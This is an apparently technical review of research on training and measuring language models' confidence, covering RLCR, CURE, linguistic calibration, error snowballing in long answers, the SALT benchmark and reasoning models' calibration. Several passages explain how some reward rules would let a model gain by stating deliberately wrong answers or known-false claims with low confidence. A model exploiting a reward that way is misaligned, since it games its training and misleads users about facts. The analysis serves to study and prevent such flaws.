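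A model can't raise its reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Its confidence would be perfect, but the total reward would be zero, less than the average for an answer with some chance of being right and an accurate confidence. The logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, doesn't have this protection. It replaces the squared error with ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and an accurate confidence then earns 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, on average, which is less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer. Only answers with more than about a 65% chance of being right would earn more than zero. Damani and colleagues show that their result extends to any scoring rule with bounded penalties, as long as correctness has enough weight. They also warn that methods that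 reward calibration alone, including two from 2024 and 2025, could encourage deliberate errors.

Their reward doesn't discourage guessing, however. Because p² is never negative, an unlikely answer with an accurate low confidence still earns slightly more than zero. If a long answer earned the sum of such rewards over its claims, the model would gain by adding doubtful claims unless each one carried a penalty.

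### RLCR: one confidence for one answer

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs so that training would include questions the model had little chance of answering. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence.

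The table compares RLCR with a model trained only for correctness. Alternative confidences for that model's answers come from a separate classifier and from the average probability of the answer's tokens. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
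| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-trained model's stated confidences look like those of a model that always gives 100%, which would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 at this accuracy. RLCR almost eliminates the calibration error with little loss of accuracy, but it is less impressive at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. A constant confidence of 0.62 would have a Brier score of about 0.235, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21, and the answer's token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers better than RLCR's stated confidences did.

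On the other question sets, RLCR had the best ranking and calibration, but its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by 0.21 on average, which is too much for a reader to take the number literally. The model could also give high confidence to contradictory answers. When the researchers sampled different answers to the same question, the confidences often added up to more than 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

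Most of the calibration improvement on HotpotQA came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. RLCR still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, whereas adding the analysis to the model trained for correctness reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, the same as the separate classifier. The classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Teaching the model to write better analyses before applying RLCR raised its AUROC to 0.78, matching the classifier. However, that version's accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR, possibly because the model forgot some of what it had learned.

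Other researchers separate training for accuracy from training for confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes ReDoubt, a method that first trains for correct answers and then for confidence, using a logarithmic score with capped penalties. DCPO, the method in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), also separates the two goals. It improved calibration on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B while keeping accuracy competitive.

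### CURE: a confidence for every claim

RLCR produces one confidence score for one short answer. Liu and Wang extend confidence training to long answers with CURE, in which the model splits its answer into claims before writing the final text.

In the first part of its output, marked "think", the model works through the question, proposes claims and gives reasons for its confidence in each. In the second part, marked "decompose", it lists self-contained claims, each with a confidence from 0 to 1. In one worked example in the prompts, about the 1886 Haymarket Riot in Chicago, the claim that police killed two demonstrators at a factory the day before has a confidence of 0.4 because sources disagree about the number, while the claim that they killed several has 0.95. The system then drops claims below a chosen threshold, 0.8 in the main tests, and prompts the model to write an answer from the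 remaining claims, with their confidences beside them.

Training has three stages:

1. *Learning the format.* Llama 3.1 8B writes example outputs, and VeriScore checks the claims in them. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then corrects the confidences and the reasoning behind them. The smaller model learns to imitate 2,987 corrected examples. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards for claims that are relevant to the question, possible to verify and faithful to the "think" part.
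2. *Learning the confidences.* The model writes four outputs for each prompt, and the researchers select the one with the worst Brier score. The 70B model corrects its confidences and reasoning but leaves the claims unchanged. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, then trains the model to prefer the corrected version. Because both versions contain the same claims, the difference between them is mainly about confidence.
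3. *Learning to make correct claims.* A second round of reinforcement learning rewards each correct claim and charges a fixed cost for every claim.

For N claims with outcomes Y₁ to Y_N, the reward in the third stage is

R = Σ (Y_k − ε), with ε = 0.6.

A correct claim gains 0.4 points and a false one loses 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being correct. This is equivalent to applying the confidence target proposed by Kalai and colleagues to each claim, with t = 0.6. If this threshold, ε, were 0, every claim with any chance of being correct would be worth including, and if it were 1, no uncertain claim would be. Liu and Wang found that ε = 0.6 gave the best balance between accuracy and recall.

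An output that breaks the format or fails the relevance, verifiability or faithfulness checks receives −1. Under the rule as printed, even a well-formed list can score lower than this on a difficult question. For example, a list with 9 correct claims out of 20 earns −3.

The third stage could easily undo the second. Reinforcement learning normally makes all the tokens of a successful output more likely, including any high confidence numbers. Liu and Wang therefore *mask* the tokens that contain confidence numbers or the reasons for them, so that the reward is applied only to the wording of the claims. The confidences can still change, because the same network weights produce all the tokens. But on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce hallucinations, the third stage improved both calibration and ranking.

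### Why a single combined reward failed

Liu and Wang also tried the more direct approach of extending the RLCR reward to claims. For each claim they added a term for calibration, so the reward became

R = Σ (Y_k + 1 − (q_k − Y_k)² − ε).

They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs for the same prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. The table shows the results on FactBench with Llama 3.1 8B.

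| Training after the first stage | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Combined reward, groups of 4 | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.608 |
| Combined reward, groups of 16 | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Combined reward, groups of 16, reweighted | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| Calibration only, GRPO | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
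| Calibration only, DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO, then correctness (full CURE) | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

The combined reward improved accuracy nearly as much as CURE, but AUROC stayed near 0.62. About 95% of the confidences rose above 0.9, whether or not the claims were correct. This problem doesn't show in the Brier scores, which were slightly better than CURE's in the two runs with groups of 16. It shows in how well the confidences rank correct claims above incorrect ones, which Liu and Wang consider the more useful measure.

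In theory, stating the true probability still maximises the combined reward for each claim, but the model has to learn this from noisy comparisons, which is difficult. Liu and Wang give two explanations. First, most claims become correct as training proceeds, so stating high confidence for every claim lowers the reward only slightly. If 84% of claims are correct, stating 0.95 for all of them earns only 0.012 points per claim less than stating 0.84.

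Second, GRPO compares whole outputs that contain different claims. Suppose the model gives every claim a confidence of 0.95. Replacing a false claim with a true one then raises the reward by 1.9 points, while lowering the confidence of a claim that has a 45% chance of being true from 0.95 to 0.45 raises it by only 0.25 on average. Differences in the claims therefore affect the reward much more than differences in calibration. Reweighting the rare false claims addressed the first problem but barely changed the AUROC. Removing the reward for correctness didn't help either, because the outputs still contained different claims. DPO avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same output.

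The experiment doesn't rule out every combined reward, and one with a different penalty per claim might have worked better. In the printed formula, the added 1 gives a false claim stated with zero confidence a reward of 1 − ε, or 0.4 if ε was 0.6 as in the main experiments. The model would therefore gain by listing claims it knew to be false, though the relevance check may have limited this. Without the added 1, a claim would raise the expected reward only if its probability of being true exceeded √0.6, or about 0.77.

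### How well CURE works

CURE's accuracy was 84.4% on FactBench, 90.2% on LongFact and 65.9% on biographies. A method that uses reinforcement learning to reward precision, detail and relevance scored 77.1%, 79.4% and 47.1%. Part of the difference may be because CURE leaves out claims with confidence below 0.8 and the other method doesn't. The answers were also split into claims differently, because VeriScore extracted the claims from the other method's answers while CURE supplied its own. The earlier example of Mary Anning's death shows how much such choices can matter. VeriScore's verifier also supplied the labels for both training and testing, so CURE may have learned some of the verifier's biases.

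CURE's confidences are less convincing than its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.667 on FactBench. On biographies, CURE had an ECE of 0.189 and an AUROC of 0.676, both worse than the untrained model's token probabilities, which had an ECE of 0.124 and an AUROC of 0.691. Liu and Wang attribute the untrained model's good calibration to its generally low confidence matching its low accuracy of 45.7%. That could explain its lower ECE but not its higher AUROC.

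CURE's Brier score was 0.195 on FactBench and 0.268 on biographies. If the accuracy figures refer to the same claims, giving every claim a confidence equal to the dataset's average accuracy would have scored better, at about 0.13 and 0.22. The comparison also left out resampling. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports an AUROC of 0.83 for resampling on biographies written by Llama 3 8B, a similar model. The claims and verifiers differ, so a direct comparison is unreliable, but there is little evidence that training ranks claims better than resampling does. Training's advantage is that the model writes only one set of claims instead of several full answers.

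A smaller reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, improved similarly. On FactBench, its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 80.4% and its AUROC from 0.512 to 0.661. But on biographies, its accuracy was only 24.6% after training, with an ECE of 0.256. Both tested models are small, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on the largest current models, which know more and make different mistakes.

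LoVeC, one of the methods listed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), also uses reinforcement learning to train models to state better confidences in long-form text. *Only Say What You Know* compares its own training method with two that reward factual accuracy directly, one using a continuous VeriScore reward and the other an all-or-nothing reward that relies on retrieved evidence. Rewarding accuracy may make a text more accurate without showing readers which remaining claims are doubtful.

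### Hedged prose and the reader's forecast

A list of claims with numbers is convenient for software but awkward to read. People usually express uncertainty within a sentence, for example with "probably" or "I'm fairly sure". Band, Li and colleagues (*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, 2024) train a model to write this way by scoring the forecasts a reader makes from the text.

Suppose a model writes a paragraph about Mary Anning, and a reader uses only that paragraph to answer the question "Where did she die?" If the paragraph gives Lyme Regis a 60% chance and London 30%, the reader should forecast the same probabilities. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the true answer. Anning died in Lyme Regis, so the reward is ln 0.6 = −0.51. It would be −0.01 if the paragraph confidently named Lyme Regis and the reader gave that answer 99%, and −4.6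 if the paragraph confidently named London and the reader gave Lyme Regis only 1%. The text is *linguistically calibrated* for a reader if the reader's forecasts from it are calibrated.

The logarithmic score is safe in Band and colleagues' method because it is applied to the probability of the true answer, so a text that leads readers away from that answer scores very poorly. It would encourage deliberate errors in RLCR, which scores the model's confidence in an answer the model itself chooses, because the model could choose an answer it knows to be wrong.

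Llama 2 7B first wrote many paragraphs in response to the same prompt. A larger model, Claude 2, then summarised them in one paragraph that expressed confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band as the answer to a music question and 5% named another, the summary would reflect those shares. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly, so it no longer has to write many versions of each answer to estimate its confidence.

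The next stage was reinforcement learning on questions from TriviaQA. Human readers would have been too slow and expensive, so two trained models replaced them. One extracted the possible answers from a paragraph, and the other assigned a probability to each. The reward included a penalty when these probabilities didn't add up to 1, and another when the model being trained drifted too far from its starting point, to keep it from exploiting flaws in the two reader models.

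Band and colleagues compared their model with a version of Llama 2 7B trained by reinforcement learning for factual accuracy alone. With both human and simulated readers, their model was at least as accurate on TriviaQA, and the forecasts readers made from its texts were much better calibrated. Simulated readers also made better-calibrated forecasts on science and biomedical questions, which were absent from the training data. GPT-4 was far more accurate than any of the Llama models, but its calibration was only comparable to that of Band and colleagues' model.

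Each of these questions tested only one answer from a paragraph, so Band and colleagues also tested the model claim by claim on biographies of 500 people, a task it hadn't been trained on. Claude 2 split the biographies into claims, converted phrases such as "I believe" into probabilities using values from a study of how people interpret them, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The trained model had better accuracy and calibration than the versions that didn't express confidence.

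Part of the gain in accuracy came from making vaguer claims. Even before reinforcement learning, the hedging model was more accurate than the one trained for factual accuracy, which Band and colleagues attribute to its less precise claims. A statement that someone influenced the design of racing cars is easier to get right than the year he joined a team. Hedging can also mislead. The sample biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne gives his birthplace as either Ireland or Scotland, but Byrne is South African, so a reader who trusted the hedge would divide the probability between two wrong answers.

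Calibration in this sense also depends on the reader. In the tests, readers were told to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text. People interpret words such as "likely" differently, so a text that leads to calibrated forecasts for one reader may not do so for another.

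## How errors and confidence change along a long output

Because later text depends on earlier text, one false claim can make further false claims more likely and also make them look well supported.

Suppose a biography says that Mary Anning died in London, which has a 30% chance of being right, and then that her grave is in London. If the first claim is true, the second is true 95% of the time. If the first is false, the second is true 2% of the time. The chance that the claim about the grave is correct is

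0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.30.

If a model has no other context, it might give a probability of 0.3 to the claim that a woman died in London and 0.3 to the claim that she is buried there. Once the text says that she died in London, the model may give a London grave a probability near 0.95. The chance that both claims are right is 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.285, which is about three times the 0.09 that comes from multiplying their separate probabilities.

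*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for how such errors might build up. Let q be the chance of an error when everything before it is correct, and let c be the influence of earlier errors. The chance of an error at step t is then

q_t ≈ q + c · (q_1 + … + q_(t−1)), which gives q_t ≈ q · (1 + c)^(t−1).

With q = 2% and c = 0.05, the chance of an error is 5% at the twentieth claim and 22% at the fiftieth. The formula is illustrative, and these values are not fitted to data. It assumes that an error affects every later step equally, an assumption for which tests on real output give mixed support.

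### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. In their main example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not a prime number and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. When they asked GPT-4 separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The questions take several steps to answer, but both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 17%. All the questions in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to say "no" to every question about primes, for example, would also have scored low.

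In a new conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% of the false statements from its own explanations and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so many of these statements didn't come from a lack of knowledge. This supports checking a claim outside its original text, as the question-based scoring methods do. Prompting the models to reason before answering made them much more accurate, but when GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning nearly always contained a false statement of this kind. Zhang and colleagues suspected that snowballing also affects open-ended text, but they didn't test it.

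### Long answers with exact labels

Studying how errors spread requires a reliable label for every part of an answer, because a verifier's mistakes could also cluster. Amit and colleagues (ICML 2026) avoid this problem in SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target) by using exact labels. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six tasks with a total of 54,797 units.

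| Task | What the model has to write | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | The entries of the product of two matrices | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix multiplied by every entry of another | 8,618 |
| DNA translation | The complement of a DNA sequence (A for T, C for G and vice versa) | 28,972 |
| Code | The output of a Python function | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | All variables whose truth value follows from given formulas | 8,410 |
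| Words collection | All words of one kind in a passage, such as colours, in order | 6,000 |

A program splits each final answer into units and compares each unit with the one at the same position in the correct answer. The overall results weight all six tasks equally, so the DNA task doesn't dominate them.

The DNA task needs only a fixed substitution rule, but on average just 37.8% of the units were correct, compared with 39.5% for logic and 68.0% for code. Strict matching by position contributes to such low scores. If a model skips one unit, everything after it shifts by one place and most of it counts as wrong, even if the model made no other mistake. Amit and colleagues also tried a method that allows for skipped units, which raised the scores, especially on logic. They kept strict matching for their main results because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still a mistake.

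Units near the end of an answer were less often correct than those near the beginning, and errors tended to follow errors. When 15% of the preceding units were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. The pattern was weaker for code and stronger for Kronecker products. This doesn't show that early errors cause later ones, because a weak model or a hard question will produce errors throughout an answer even if none of them influences another.

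### Corrupting and repairing earlier units

To test for a causal effect, Amit and colleagues edited the models' own answers to the DNA task. They chose a position, changed some of the units before it, and had the model write the unit at that position again. Some edits replaced correct units with random wrong ones, and others corrected wrong units. They compared each result with the same model's output at the same position after the unedited text. The correct value of a unit depends only on the input, so editing earlier units never changes the right answer.

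They then estimated how the chance that the next unit is correct depends on the share of correct units in the whole preceding answer and the share among the last ten. With each share adjusted for the other, the average slopes were 0.37 and 0.19. A change of 10 percentage points in the overall share therefore shifts the chance by about 3.7 points, about twice the 1.9-point shift from the same change in the last ten.

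However, the slopes imply that a single recent error lowers the chance of a correct next unit more than a single earlier error does. If 60 units come before the target, one wrong unit lowers the overall share by 1.7 points, which reduces that chance by about 0.6 points. If the wrong unit is among the last ten, it also lowers their share by 10 points, and the chance falls by about 2.5 points in total. The overall share has the larger slope because it covers many more units.

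Edits that lowered the overall share of correct units reduced the chance of a correct next unit by 21 points on average, while edits that raised the share increased that chance by only 8 points.

These effects are much smaller than the original pattern suggests. At a slope of 0.37, making 15% of the earlier units wrong would lower the success rate by about 6 points, whereas in the unedited answers the success rate was only about 50% when 15% of units were wrong. The effect isn't linear, so the first few errors may reduce success more than the average slope implies, and the original pattern covers all six tasks. Still, much of the original pattern probably comes from weak models and hard questions.

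Amit and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as an answer gets longer, even with the correctness of the earlier units held constant. This is only an association, because they didn't vary length experimentally. They describe the effect as bounded, with 95% of the fall happening by about 67 units. For an answer with no earlier errors, their fitted accuracy falls from 92% at the start to about 23% at the longest lengths.

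Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect in a task where models keep a running total over many turns. When they inserted wrong totals into the history, later accuracy fell by more than length alone could explain. Larger models were also affected, but models that reason before answering were not. In SALT, by contrast, errors followed errors in both reasoning and ordinary models. That comparison involved no editing, so it can't separate the influence of earlier errors from the question's difficulty.

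In both experiments, a model has to keep its place in a sequence or carry a number forward. For example, random errors in the DNA output may make the model lose its place in the input. Writing factual prose has no close equivalent to these tasks, so the results may not apply to it.

### Tests on prose

In the closest experiment on prose, an early error had almost no lasting effect on accuracy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies, falsified the first sentence (for example, by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943), and had the model continue. The accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Accuracy over everything after the first sentence was 91.2% with the falsified opening and 90.8% with the original.

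In unedited biographies, errors in neighbouring claims were only weakly correlated (about 0.1), and errors in claims further apart were not reliably correlated. But accuracy fell as the biographies got longer, from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned well. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, and a long preceding text did not by itself make new text less accurate.

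This doesn't rule out snowballing in prose, because a wrong date of birth affects little else in a biography. Falsifying a claim that affects more of the text, such as the person's profession, would be a tougher test.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found that errors clustered much more strongly in smaller models. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters each answered five questions about one topic in a single response. Accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. Accuracy was 45% when the preceding answer was right, but 24% after three wrong answers in a row. Half of the topics were popular Wikipedia pages and half were obscure ones, so a run of errors may simply mean that the topic was obscure. The later questions may also have been harder. But nearly all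 the models were more accurate when they answered the same questions one at a time, so combining the questions causes at least part of the loss.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reduces the influence of the topic by comparing claims only in answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims. In those answers, 50% of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported after an unsupported claim, compared with 29% after a supported one. Across all answers, the figures were 65% and 23%, so differences between answers explain part of the gap. The remaining gap could also have causes other than snowballing, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence or concern the same obscure detail and can be wrong together without one causing the other.

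Chakrabarti also finds that larger models' error rates grow faster over the course of an answer, relative to the rate at the start, and concludes that larger models are less reliable. But on one set of prompts, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was far more accurate than the 0.6-billion-parameter version at both the start and the end. Its share of unsupported claims rose from 11% to about 28%, while the smaller model's rose from 63% to about 72%.

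In a further experiment, Chakrabarti adjusted a model's word probabilities wherever they differed sharply from those of a larger model. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. Some of this reduction may come from the larger model's knowledge rather than from stopping the spread of errors.

Errors can be most frequent in the middle of a long text rather than towards the end. In long model-written stories, contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through, according to *Lost in Stories* (2026). The facts they contradict mostly appear between 15% and 30%.

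Clustering makes calibration tests less certain, whatever its cause. If the outcomes of n claims in one answer have an average correlation of ρ, a set of N claims provides about as much information on accuracy as N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent claims. With 25 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 claims provide about as much information as 294 independent ones. Margins of error should therefore come from resampling whole answers, as Chakrabarti does, because resampling individual claims would make the margins too narrow.

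### Confidence from beginning to end

A score's calibration can change considerably within an answer. In SALT, the average token probability of a unit had an ECE of about 0.2 near the beginning and above 0.5 near the end. After histogram binning, the error was high at first and much lower for most of the answer. A correction fitted to all positions together is probably too pessimistic about the first units, which are right more often. Developers could let the correction vary with position, much as Liu and Wu's methods let it vary between groups of people.

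Where one would look for errors also depends on which confidence score is used. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports that in prose answers, confidence falls steadily through the answer when the model judges its own claims, but is lowest in the middle when it is estimated by resampling.

False claims that follow other false claims may be harder to detect. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, where a high value signals doubt, on unsupported claims by four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first unsupported claim in an answer. The follow-on errors were also nearly four times as common. The comparison didn't include supported claims at similar positions, so it doesn't show how much the lower entropy harms the ranking of right and wrong claims.

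SALT's low within-answer AUROC, between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, can't be due to verifier errors. The scores of correct and incorrect units overlapped heavily. When Amit and colleagues pooled all answers, scores for whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, separated correct from incorrect significantly better than scores for single units did. The difference was small for DNA and large for words collection. A reader may therefore be able to use a low score to find a doubtful row, but not to tell which number in it is wrong.

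Scores based on token probabilities did better than stated confidences on both calibration and ranking. The highest token probability in a unit was best for calibration, by a tiny margin, and the sum of the log-probabilities was best for ranking. Binning gave the lowest ECE but made the ranking worse, so Amit and colleagues used whichever calibration method worked best for each measure. A developer who needs one score for both calibration and ranking can't expect to match both sets of results.

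They didn't test resampling, which did much better than token probabilities on biographies in the comparison by Fan and colleagues, so it is unclear whether token probabilities would also be best for prose. The ranking of the scores they did test also depended on the task. It agreed fairly well with the ranking on the mathematics competition AIME when they scored whole lines, but only weakly with the ranking on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro.

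### The reasoning trade-off

Amit and colleagues also compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, where only one model in each pair was trained to reason. In relative terms, this training increased the share of correct units by 78.2% and improved the ECE by 60.8%, but reduced the AUROC by 23.3%. That reduction would lower an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

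The size of the trade-off is uncertain. In a separate analysis, the same paper gives median changes of about 78% for correctness, 16% for ECE and −5% for AUROC. A 5% reduction would lower an AUROC of 0.70 only to about 0.67. Also asking the reasoning models to think step by step didn't make them more accurate, but it increased the median drop in AUROC to about 12%.

The improvement in calibration seems to come entirely from higher accuracy. Reasoning models had an ECE 0.082 lower on average. In a statistical model, their greater accuracy accounted for a reduction of about 0.10, and reasoning itself for an increase of 0.005, which was indistinguishable from zero. But the analysis included only nine reasoning models and assumed that ECE changes linearly with accuracy. Another analysis in the paper contradicts that assumption. Higher accuracy was associated with better calibration among models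 with fewer than 60% of units correct, but with worse calibration among the rest. Further gains in accuracy may therefore not improve the calibration of models that are already accurate.

Amit and colleagues suggest that long reasoning makes correct and incorrect units look more alike. SALT's confidence measure may add to this effect because it scores only the tokens of the final answer. A reasoning model may already have worked out each number in its reasoning trace, so writing the answer is mostly copying. Wrong numbers are as easy to copy as right ones, so both could have token probabilities near 1 even if the trace contained clear signs of doubt.

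## How well reasoning models' confidence matches their accuracy

Unlike the SALT benchmark, most research on reasoning models assigns a single confidence to the final answer, so it doesn't show whether confidence in the separate claims in a page of text would match their accuracy.

Even for single answers, some researchers find that reasoning makes models' confidence more accurate, while others find that it makes models overconfident. Much of this apparent conflict arises because studies measure confidence in different ways. When models state their confidence as a number, reasoning models are usually better calibrated than others. Token probabilities of the final answer usually become less informative once a model has written a reasoning trace, while agreement between repeated answers mostly becomes more informative. The results also depend on difficulty, because overconfidence grows as questions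 get harder.

### Confidence stated as a number

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models in 36 settings, and the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of them. They were also better calibrated on knowledge questions that both kinds of model answered about equally well, so higher accuracy can't explain the whole difference. The paper credits "slow thinking", in which a model explores alternatives and adjusts its confidence as it goes. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to think this way.

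*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six were chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and when judging whether supplied answers were true. All but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

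The clearest comparison of the two groups comes from LifeEval, a test that Michael and colleagues designed. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare it with the one the model stated.

| Model or group | Average score | Average confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | Confidences that are multiples of 5% |
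|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 | 61.1% |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 | 91.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 | 98.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chat) | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 | 48.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 | 100% |

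The best possible average score was 56.8%, so the reasoning models and chat models guessed almost equally well and differed mainly in their confidence. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

The fifth column is the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the best achievable probability of being right. If that probability falls from 90% to 10% and the model always guesses well, its stated confidence falls by about 66 points with a slope of 0.17, about 22 points with a slope of 0.73, and not at all with a slope of 1. Claude Haiku 3 was therefore about as confident of being right to within a year as to within twenty.

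Rounding seems to matter much less. Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4's confidences were multiples of 5%, yet its calibration error was lower than any chat model's.

LifeEval doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Michael and colleagues also told the chat models to reason step by step, so the comparison is between models trained to reason and models prompted to do so. The chat group included older and smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they grouped with the chat models although it can reason at length, had a slope close to the average for the reasoning group. The task is also unusual because the uncertainty is about how long people live. A model can calculate the right confidence from memorized life tables, which is a different skill from detecting that a fact it recalled may be wrong.

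### Hard questions and easy benchmarks

Across all 11 models, the average confidence that a guess was within one year of the correct answer was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the *hard-easy effect*. Michael and colleagues suggest that it arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. As questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence.

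A model can therefore look underconfident on one benchmark and overconfident on another even if it assigns confidence the same way on both. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were well calibrated on two older benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, but poorly calibrated on StrategyQA, GPQA and SimpleQA. According to the paper, overconfidence is hard to detect when accuracy is nearly perfect. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.03 if it is right 97% of the time, but 0.50 if it is right half the time.

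Excluding some answers from scoring can also hide how hard a test is. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 law school puzzles. They also dropped 54 replies in which models hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure".

### More reasoning by the same model

Comparisons between models mix the effect of reasoning with differences in size and training. Hiremath and Hiremath (*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, 2026) avo
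ided this by varying how much a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, reasoned before answering. They gave it 47 trick questions on topics such as counting, probability and logic, and asked for its confidence after each answer. They argue that more reasoning can make a model overconfident. The table shows their results, with average confidence calculated from the other figures.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
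|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Reason in two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Give a step-by-step solution | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Try several approaches and check | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

Reasoning did raise the model's confidence, but only by about three points, while accuracy rose by up to 28. The model was most overconfident when it didn't reason at all. Their case for drift rests on the reported ECE, which rises with brief reasoning and then falls. Those values can't be right if they describe the same answers, because the average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy can't be smaller than the gap between the averages:

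ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)| ≥ |overall accuracy − average confidence|.

The ECE for direct answers should therefore be at least 0.493, more than ten times the reported value.

The only remaining sign of drift is that the gap widened from 0.249 to 0.336 with step-by-step solutions. Hiremath and Hiremath estimate that they had 40 to 50 usable answers for each instruction, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Only 574 of the experiment's 1,368 replies were usable, and the researchers acknowledge that uncertain replies may have been more likely to be excluded.

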